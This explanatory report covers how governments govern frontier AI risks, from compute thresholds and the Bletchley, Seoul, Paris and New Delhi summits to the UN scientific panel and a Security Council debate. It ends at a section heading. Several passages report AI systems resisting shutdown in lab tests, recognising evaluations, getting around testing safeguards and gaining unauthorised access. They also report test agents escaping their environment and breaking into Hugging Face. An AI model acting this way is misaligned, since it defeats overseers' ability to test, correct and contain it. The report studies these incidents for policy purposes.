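# How governments govern the risks of frontier AI, from international agreements to national and US state laws

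## What are frontier AI risks, and why are they an international problem?

Frontier AI governance is the set of promises, standards and laws governments use to try to limit the worst risks of the most capable AI systems. The field is young. The first government summit on AI safety took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, the European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024, and California and New York passed their own laws in 2025.

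A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of work, such as writing, programming and analysing data, while a specialised model does one. Because the highest capability keeps rising, lawmakers need a more fixed definition, and their definitions differ. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, starts with the broader category of a "foundation model", which is trained on broad data, produces general output and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The bill then defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation. A weather-forecasting model of any size would not qualify, because its output is not general.

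### The risks that lawmakers name

Lawmakers agree on a core set of severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares six US state bills with European, international and company frameworks. It found that all six bills cover the same three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most of the bills add loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it.

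The evidence for these risks varies in strength. A recent official account is the July 2026 preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 scientists that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025.

The worry about CBRN weapons is mostly that AI could give novices some of the expertise needed to make them, such as the rare skills required to produce a dangerous pathogen. The Panel points to studies in which AI progressively lowered the expertise needed to develop and deploy bioengineered agents, but it says it cannot yet draw confident conclusions about the extent of the risk. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Failing to rule out such help is weaker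 evidence of danger than demonstrating it.

The evidence on cyberattacks is much firmer. In the spring of 2026, a new class of models, the best known of which was Anthropic's Mythos, found many previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets. On CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce known vulnerabilities across 1,507 tasks, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. The same skill helps attackers exploit flaws and defenders patch them, so it is not purely harmful. California's definition covers only cyberattacks in which the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it may exclude a human hacker who uses a model as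 a tool.

Loss of control is harder to judge. The Panel reports laboratory cases in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and it warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in tests less reassuring. It knows of no dependable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Laboratory scenarios are artificial, though, and a model that resists shutdown in one may not do so in ordinary use. By September 2026, political leaders were also citing events outside the laboratory. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They did not identify the incidents.

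Some governments go further and include risks to society at large. The EU uses the term systemic risk for large-scale harm that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* quotes the AI Act's definition, which includes negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and "the society as a whole". Large-scale manipulation is one example. The Panel cites research in which adjustments after a model's initial training made it up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people as well as true ones. American state legislators have instead written their laws around catastrophic risk, which they measure in deaths or property damage from a single incident. Manipulation that slightly shifts millions of opinions would rarely count under that measure, even if its total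 effect were large.

### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Most of these laws have to define which models they cover, and they usually do so by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, which measures speed in operations per second.

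A simple approximation works well for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training text. The factor of six comes from adding up the operations in the two parts of each training step. First the computer runs the text through the model to produce a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter for every token (a multiplication and an addition). Then it works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

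Take a model with 500 billion parameters and a training text of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

This model's training compute is above 10^25, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, but below California's threshold of 10^26. If the developer doubled both the parameters and the training text, the compute would quadruple to 1.8 × 10^26 and exceed California's threshold too.

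PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces a much smaller example from the European Commission's guidelines that fits the formula. A model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, takes 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware they use. In another of the Commission's examples, 370,000 hours of work by Nvidia H100 chips amount to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which implies that each chip performed about 490 trillion operations a second.

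Lawmakers have set legal thresholds by training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, partly because a model's capabilities are hard to measure. Models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests, and the best ones now score almost perfectly on many of them, so a threshold based on test scores would soon be out of date or in dispute. The European Commission preferred a single threshold that developers can estimate to a list of tasks or capabilities, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (GPAI means general-purpose AI). Developers can also work out compute before training begins, so legal duties can start before a dangerous model exists. California's legislators had similar concerns. When the responsible department recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the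 law covers them and whether outsiders can check. A high threshold also spares small companies.

CSIS traces the compute threshold in most of the state bills to a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which also served as a benchmark for the EU's negotiators. Compute is an imperfect measure of risk. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

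### The case for acting internationally, and the case against

Governments usually deal with dangerous products at home, so an international approach needs some justification. *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (Dennis, Clare and colleagues, 2024) lists four factors that push governments towards one: harm that crosses borders, companies that can move to wherever rules are weakest, unequal capacity to govern, and the need for compatible rules. In debates about frontier AI, these factors mostly appear as three arguments.

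One reason frontier AI risks are an international problem is that the harm does not stay in the country where the model was made. The Linux kernel runs on most of the world's servers, so a flaw that a model finds in it exposes machines in nearly every country at once. The problem is greater with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. After release, the developer cannot take the model back, and users anywhere can retrain it to weaken its safeguards. Even a country with strict rules is therefore exposed to models from countries that have none.

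Another argument is that frontier AI development is concentrated in two countries, while its risks extend to many others. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world combined. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. Over a billion people use conversational AI every week, and most of their governments cannot build, inspect or audit the systems. An international arrangement may be the only way for these governments to have any say over the risks they bear. This concentration probably helps explain why the leaders' call of September 2026, which asked UN members to explore a new international institution, had no American or Chinese signatories when it was published.

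The third argument concerns rivalry. Suppose two governments would each like all developers to spend several months testing a model before release. If only one requires it, its companies fall months behind the other's. Neither can be sure what the other will do, so both may drop the requirement and end up with less testing than either wanted. The Panel thinks shared standards could help avoid this kind of "race to the bottom". The pressure is visible in the Trump administration's turn towards deregulation, which CSIS describes as part of an effort to win an AI race, particularly against China. The argument holds as long as governments believe that careful testing might lose a country its lead, whether or not it would.

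One objection is that national rules could be enough, because so few companies in so few countries build frontier models. By the Panel's figures, the United States and China together accounted for 94 of the 107 notable models of 2025 and for 90% of the computing power in the largest clusters. By regulating their own companies, these two governments would cover nearly everything without a treaty or a new institution. A country with a large market can also set conditions for the foreign companies that sell there. Some convergence has happened without a treaty. CSIS finds that American, European and company frameworks share a core of safety plans, risk assessments, mitigation and public disclosure, and it attributes much of this to the same experts and companies taking part in each process.

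Dennis and colleagues partly support the objection. They consider international cooperation complex and costly, with low or mixed benefits in areas such as data privacy, chip distribution and bias. But they see strong benefits from cooperating on model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management and the oversight of companies that rent out computing power, all of which matter for frontier risks.

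A useful agreement might indeed need very few members. But the objection is a much weaker answer to the argument from rivalry, because the two governments that would have to regulate have the most reason to fear each other's progress. It also assumes that the number of developers will stay small. California's legislators thought that number might grow, and wrote in their bill that models from smaller companies could pose catastrophic risks in the future.

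### Voluntary commitments, binding rules and four levels of government

Governments at any level can seek voluntary commitments or impose binding rules. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company or government that no court or regulator can enforce. A binding rule is a treaty, law or regulation that creates legal duties. Voluntary commitments are quicker to obtain and easier to revise, which helps when the technology changes every few months, but a company that breaks one risks little beyond its reputation. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, their written plans for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law.

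Voluntary commitments can become legal requirements. California's legislators observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, found the reporting inconsistent, and made publication compulsory for the largest companies. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the law as an attempt to turn years of corporate promises into something that the public can monitor and the authorities can enforce.

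Governments work together on frontier AI at summits and through bodies such as the United Nations. There is no world legislature, and a treaty binds only the countries that join it. It usually applies to companies through the national laws those countries pass to implement it. Most international agreements on frontier AI are voluntary.

In practice, the regional level means the European Union. It can pass laws that apply directly in all 27 member countries, and those laws also apply to a developer in California or Hangzhou that offers its models on the European market.

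National governments have the widest set of tools. They can pass laws, fine companies, control exports, test models for security risks and decide which systems their agencies buy. But they differ considerably in how far they want to use these powers on AI, and only a handful have a frontier developer within their borders.

US states can pass their own AI laws unless federal law displaces them (pre-emption). California is a special case because several leading developers have their headquarters there. Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI when the first states acted, so some of the first binding American rules on the most advanced models were state laws.

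## What have the AI summits agreed, and were the promises kept?

Most of what governments have promised one another about frontier AI comes from five meetings. Four were part of a regular series of summits, held at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. French President Emmanuel Macron convened the fifth separately, in Paris in November 2026. All five produced voluntary commitments, and the list of governments backing them changed each time.

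| Meeting | Who endorsed the main text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | Yes | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | 61 signatories | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | Yes | Yes |
| Paris, November 2026 | 9 governments and 9 companies | No | No |

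The United States and China have endorsed the same text only twice, and both times it committed them to very little. The promises that an outsider could check came mainly from Seoul and, to a lesser extent, the 2026 Paris Declaration, and China signed neither.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The first summit produced *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentionally or not, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies, including tools for safety testing. Each country could still classify risks in its own way.

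The agreement contained few commitments that a government could break. The signatories met again in 2024, as promised, and the scientific panel that came out of the summit had an interim report ready by then.

On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies went further, recognising in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) the importance of governments and developers working together on testing. China had signed the main declaration but was not part of this group.

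### What companies and governments promised in Seoul

The Seoul summit of May 2024 matters most for judging compliance because companies made promises there with a deadline. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

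In broad terms, each company's framework had to set a threshold at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable without adequate precautions. The company had to explain how it chose the threshold and give examples of situations that would cross it. It also had to assess its models before release and, as appropriate, before and during training, and monitor how close they were to the threshold. It had to set out in advance which safeguards it would use and what it would do if a model reached the threshold. If no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

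Suppose a company decides not to tolerate a model that gives a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company may still release the model if it adds filters or other safeguards and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable. If it cannot reach that conclusion, it has to stop.

That is a serious promise as written, but the company makes every important decision. It picks the threshold, runs the tests and judges its own safeguards. "Trusted actors" should have some input into the thresholds, including governments "as appropriate". The signatories can also revise their approach later if they tell the public and give reasons. The requirement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold limits their discretion somewhat, because it rules out thresholds too vague to test.

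Governments made a similar promise. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the leaders' declaration, which mainly supports cooperation between AI safety institutes (government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks), and a longer statement by ministers. The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which frontier models would pose severe risks without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. They gave two examples of worrying capabilities: a model might meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

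The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as the first agreement between countries to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers themselves were more cautious, writing of a plan and an "ambition", and they did not say what would happen if a model crossed a threshold. China attended the ministerial session but did not join the agreement, according to MLex (2024), a regulatory news service.

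### Did the signatories keep the Seoul promises?

Publication is the easiest promise to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, so at least four of the sixteen original signatories still had none ten months after the deadline. The real number may be higher, because some of the twelve may not be original signatories. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025.

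Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already written frameworks before the summit, so it did not prompt all twelve. But up to nine companies published one for the first time after Seoul, a visible change for a voluntary commitment.

The content of the frameworks is less impressive. Stelling and her co-authors at the nonprofit SaferAI scored each one against 65 weighted criteria, taken from a risk management model that draws on aviation, nuclear power and finance. They gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

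They also calculated that an imaginary company that copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Much of the shortfall is therefore in measures that at least one company has already committed to take. The gap is widest for governance (who takes decisions and who checks them), where the imaginary company would score 75% against a median of 20%. It would score only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet does this well.

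These percentages do not measure how much of the Seoul commitments each company has kept. The benchmark is stricter than the Seoul text, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Several of their detailed findings do bear directly on what the companies promised, however:

- **Thresholds.** Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds rest on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition attached. It is hard to see how an outsider could tell whether a model had breached one.
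- **Halting development.** Most companies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as a pause, and often leave unclear who has the final decision. The Seoul promise had no such qualification.
- **Explaining changes.** Some companies weakened their commitments in later versions without clear justification. In Seoul they had undertaken to give reasons.
- **Accountability.** Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a position similar to a dedicated executive risk officer.

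Several companies also measure their risk relative to their competitors' risk. If one lowers its standards, the others can follow without breaking their own frameworks, so such frameworks give little protection against a race to the bottom.

The study covers what companies have written down, which Stelling and colleagues warn may not match what they do. A company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests. The scores also involve subjective judgement and reflect whether a commitment is present more than how good it is. SaferAI is not neutral, since it later backed the 2026 Paris Declaration, but anyone can check its published reasoning. Another tracker, the AI Safety Index from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, uses 33 indicators and assesses the companies more broadly but their frameworks in less depth.

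Governments kept their promises less well than the companies did. Ministers hoped to propose shared thresholds by February 2025, but none of the later declarations contains any, so each company was left to set its own.

### From safety to investment: Paris 2025 and New Delhi

The frameworks were due at the third summit, but its organisers had lost interest in them. France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and widened it to innovation and economic opportunity. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary by the Cambridge AI risk researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for RUSI, a British defence think tank, reports that companies presented their frameworks in hotels around Paris, at events that participating organisations had hastily arranged themselves. It adds that the new *International AI Safety Report* was discussed in a back room. On the main stage, Macron announced €109 billion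 of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a €200 billion fund.

The participating governments considered three statements, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The first called for policies on economic development, the environment and fair access to AI. The second dealt with work. Only 26 of about 60 countries supported the third, which dealt with autonomous weapons. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that the main declaration had 61 signatories, including China, India, France and Germany.

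The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign, for different reasons. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security. The American government said less about its reasons. Many observers suspected that it disliked the language on diversity and inclusion, and *The Times* reported that it had demanded the removal of any mention of existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit, "I am not here to talk about AI safety."

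RUSI's commentator attributes the change to a political realignment after the American election and a general decline in willingness to regulate. Competition also contributed, because Europe wanted to catch up with the United States and China, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a powerful open-weight model. DeepLearning.AI's article welcomed the change as a shift from "unrealistic risks" to practical concerns, a view that is much harder to defend after what AI systems did in 2026.

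The New Delhi summit continued the trend a year later, with more signatures. Its declaration, reproduced in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi (February 18)* (2026), covers access to AI, skills, science, energy efficiency and economic growth. A short passage on security supports "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk", which may help explain why the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the United Kingdom all endorsed it. Three more countries joined afterwards, bringing the total to 91 signatories.

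In New Delhi, companies made new promises to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems and to test their models better in languages and cultures that developers tend to neglect (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Both promises are useful, but neither has much to do with severe risks. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute complained that people had discussed loss of control and national security in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", without any effect on the official outcome.

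India still had reason to be satisfied, because its electronics minister expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech and encouraged other countries to build on American technology.

### The 2026 Paris Declaration

Safety returned to the agenda in the autumn of 2026. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, links the new concern to AI agents that had tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. France had not signed the leaders' Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September, as Le Monde Informatique reported in *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Macron held his own meeting seven weeks later.

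Around 50 people, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, took part on 9 November, in person or by video. They produced a text with three commitments. The French presidency (Élysée) published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), while the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has the fullest list of signatories.

**Common evaluation.** Governments, researchers and developers agree to establish a common framework, with shared technical standards, for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They name cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control as priorities. They also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and stress-test results.

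**Accountability.** The signatories promise to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight and with independent evaluation. Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and build mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Governments recognise that the law should make clear who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders.

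**Incident sharing.** The signatories commit to sharing information about serious incidents, reporting them and warning of them early. Governments will offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, including company employees. The signatories have not settled the details, but they see value in aligning how they classify incidents and in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The nine governments on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Other counts exist because the declaration stayed open to new endorsements. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone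 and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The Canadian version also omits the word "verification", which the French and Dutch versions include in the list of areas where the participants wanted immediate results.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion but that the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Only five of the sixteen original signatories of the Seoul commitments are on the Dutch list: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

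CeSIA, a French AI safety group, objected that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and the text largely supports this. It contains no deadlines or penalties and creates no body to check compliance. It says developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and consistent with their existing practices, so a company that already works with outside evaluators may not have to change anything. There are still no shared limits on risk, two and a half years after ministers in Seoul said they would work on them.

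The declaration is weaker than the Seoul commitments on halting development. Developers promised in Seoul to stop development if they could not bring a risk below a threshold. In Paris they promised to have the means to shut a model down, without saying when they would use them.

In other respects it goes further than the Seoul text, which had little on how companies and governments should warn each other about incidents and nothing on whistleblowers. The promise to comply with national safety standards could also become important, but only where a national authority has set some. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the authority best placed to oversee them is part of the US government, which did not sign.

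### Do voluntary texts prepare binding ones?

Supporters of the summits often defend weak agreements as a first step. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for instance, told Nolan he hoped the modest promises companies made in New Delhi were the start of "a process leading to binding international agreements".

The Seoul commitments offer the best evidence for this view. Stelling and colleagues point out that the EU and California now have legal rules that refer to safety frameworks. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, which requires them to give the regulator a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for violating it. Such laws are easier to pass when many of the companies concerned already have a framework and cannot plausibly call it impractical.

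It is less clear that the summit caused these laws. The EU had negotiated most of its AI Act before the Seoul summit, and three leading developers already had frameworks by then. The summit probably helped spread an existing practice, which legislators could then use.

The legal rules can also share the weaknesses of the voluntary documents. If a framework says that a company "may consider" a pause, a regulator will struggle to prove that the company violated it by not pausing. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation in California. Companies also have a reason to promise less if the law enforces their own promises.

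Between countries, the record is much poorer. *State of AI Governance, 2025*, from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, concludes that summits are mostly places to share concerns and do not lead to binding agreements. The report is not reliable on every detail, since it names the EU as a non-signatory of the 2025 Paris declaration where other accounts name the United Kingdom. Three years after Bletchley Park, no summit text has become a treaty, and the one plan for a common international standard, the shared risk thresholds, has produced nothing public that later summits could adopt. Voluntary promises have become law where a legislature already had power over the companies, and the summits have no such legislature.

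After the 2025 Paris summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in his RUSI commentary that governments should deal with the security risks of the most advanced models in a narrower forum, separate from the wider debate about AI and society. He thought this would make it easier to win American support, which any agreement realistically needs. The November 2026 meeting came close to this design, with a small group and a text almost entirely about frontier models, but the United States still did not sign.

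### The next summit

The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), its theme will be "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the programme. The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that the United Kingdom wants to take international AI standards to the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

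Switzerland has described its aims for the 2027 Geneva summit in two rather different ways. When President Guy Parmelin announced the summit during a visit to New Delhi, he said it would focus on international law and on building commonly accepted global rules, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. The official description from August 2026 gives equal weight to prosperity and trustworthy use, and does not mention binding rules.

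## What do the UN, the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe add?

The AI summits have no permanent staff or fixed membership, and each host chooses its own agenda. Some older international bodies are more stable. The United Nations includes almost every country. The G7 brings together the leaders of seven rich democracies. The OECD, which has 38 mostly wealthy member countries, employs many economists and policy analysts. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, writes treaties.

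| Body | Members | Main work on advanced AI | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | 193 countries | Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue | None |
| UN Security Council | 15 countries, 5 of them with a veto | Briefing on frontier AI, September 2026 | Can bind countries, but has not done so on frontier AI |
| G7 | 7 countries, with the EU taking part | Hiroshima code of conduct | None |
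| OECD | 38 countries | Public reporting on the Hiroshima code | None |
| Council of Europe | 46 countries; others can join its AI treaty | Framework Convention on AI | Binds countries that ratify, once in force |

None of these bodies can give a direct order to a company.

### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024, UN members agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual discussion between governments. The UN General Assembly settled the details eleven months later in a resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It adopted the resolution without a vote, so no country insisted on recording its opposition.

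The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The United States and China have two members each. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

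The Panel writes one report a year, plus shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. Its work must be relevant to policy but must not prescribe it, and it cannot cover military AI. The resolution gives the Panel no right to demand information from companies. The Panel depends on existing UN resources and voluntary donations, which can come from the private sector as long as they are made public.

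The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, according to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Panel also describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

Companies control most of the evidence about the safety of their models. They largely design the tests themselves, and government experts mostly receive the data that developers choose to share. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which outside experts assess to a common standard. The Panel found dozens of governance instruments in use worldwide, but little measurement of whether they work. It also cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, most of them in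 the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

The report synthesises existing research, so specialists will find little new in it. Its political value is that its authors, who include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, broadly agree that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI. Their governments are still free to ignore the report. Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026), but the Panel recommended no policies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Panel's co-chairs thought recommendations would politicise its evidence.

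The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI examined an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. In the Panel's press release on the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio says that loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were present in this case. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

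Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the Panel blamed the model for what was mainly a failure of corporate oversight, and neglected corporate liability. They also criticise the Panel's lack of transparency. The first objection is partly fair. The Panel did say that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, but it called the agents' goals the graver concern. The two explanations are compatible, since a company can be careless with a system that is also hard to control. But they point to different remedies, and the Panel, which cannot prescribe policy, is better placed to explain a technical failure than to say who should be liable for it.

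### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of up to two days at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society discuss AI. It cannot adopt rules. Two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of each session.

The first full session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to include all 193 UN members along with the private sector, academia and civil society. The sessions covered AI's opportunities, unequal access to it, safety, and human rights and oversight. Guterres called for a global governance system and proposed a child safety pledge. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

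The most informative result may have come from the more than 1,500 written submissions that the organisers received during six months of preparations. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and expertise) first, while most other groups put safety first. Many governments evidently worry at least as much about being left out of AI as about being harmed by it.

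The Geneva session produced discussion but no new commitments on frontier models. At a later meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise, some experts called the session the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape AI governance, while others found it abstract. The co-chairs of the second session, in New York in May 2027, must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. No further session is guaranteed. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel and the Dialogue in a review during its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.

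### The Security Council takes up frontier AI

The Security Council is the one UN body that can impose binding duties on every member country, provided none of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) vetoes them. It discussed AI again in an open debate in September 2025. Speakers praised the technology's potential and warned about its misuse, particularly by the military, according to the UN's summary, *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’*.

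The UN Security Council's meeting of 23 September 2026 was its first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France convened the meeting as that month's president. Because the Security Council deals with threats to international peace and security, France had to explain why commercial software belonged there. It argued that AI gives more people access to expertise that they could use for cyber, biological or chemical attacks.

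Bengio first called for international agreements on safe design, a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also called for a licensing system for frontier AI, according to Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

The heads of two leading developers also asked for international rules. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, and secure channels for warning governments and infrastructure operators about new vulnerabilities. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed starting with narrow agreements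 that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways to verify what models can do. Both companies would have to follow the resulting rules, which gives their requests some weight, although common standards would also constrain their competitors.

The governments were much further apart:

- **United States.** Michael Kratsios of the White House said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures.
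- **China.** Ambassador Fu Cong called for development and security to receive equal weight. He warned against technological cliques and "digital hegemony", and promoted open-source models, ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.
- **Russia.** Its deputy ambassador wanted each country to set its own controls and any dialogue to proceed by consensus between governments, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report for Xinhua.
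- **United Kingdom.** Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband wanted the G20 talks that his country plans for 2027 to produce a single set of global safety standards.

Neither ABC News nor Xinhua reported any decision by the UN Security Council. Three of the five countries with a veto had objected to global controls, to Western-led groupings or to rules set above the national level. A binding resolution would pass only if none of the five vetoed it, so one is unlikely soon.

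### The Hiroshima code, the OECD and Évian

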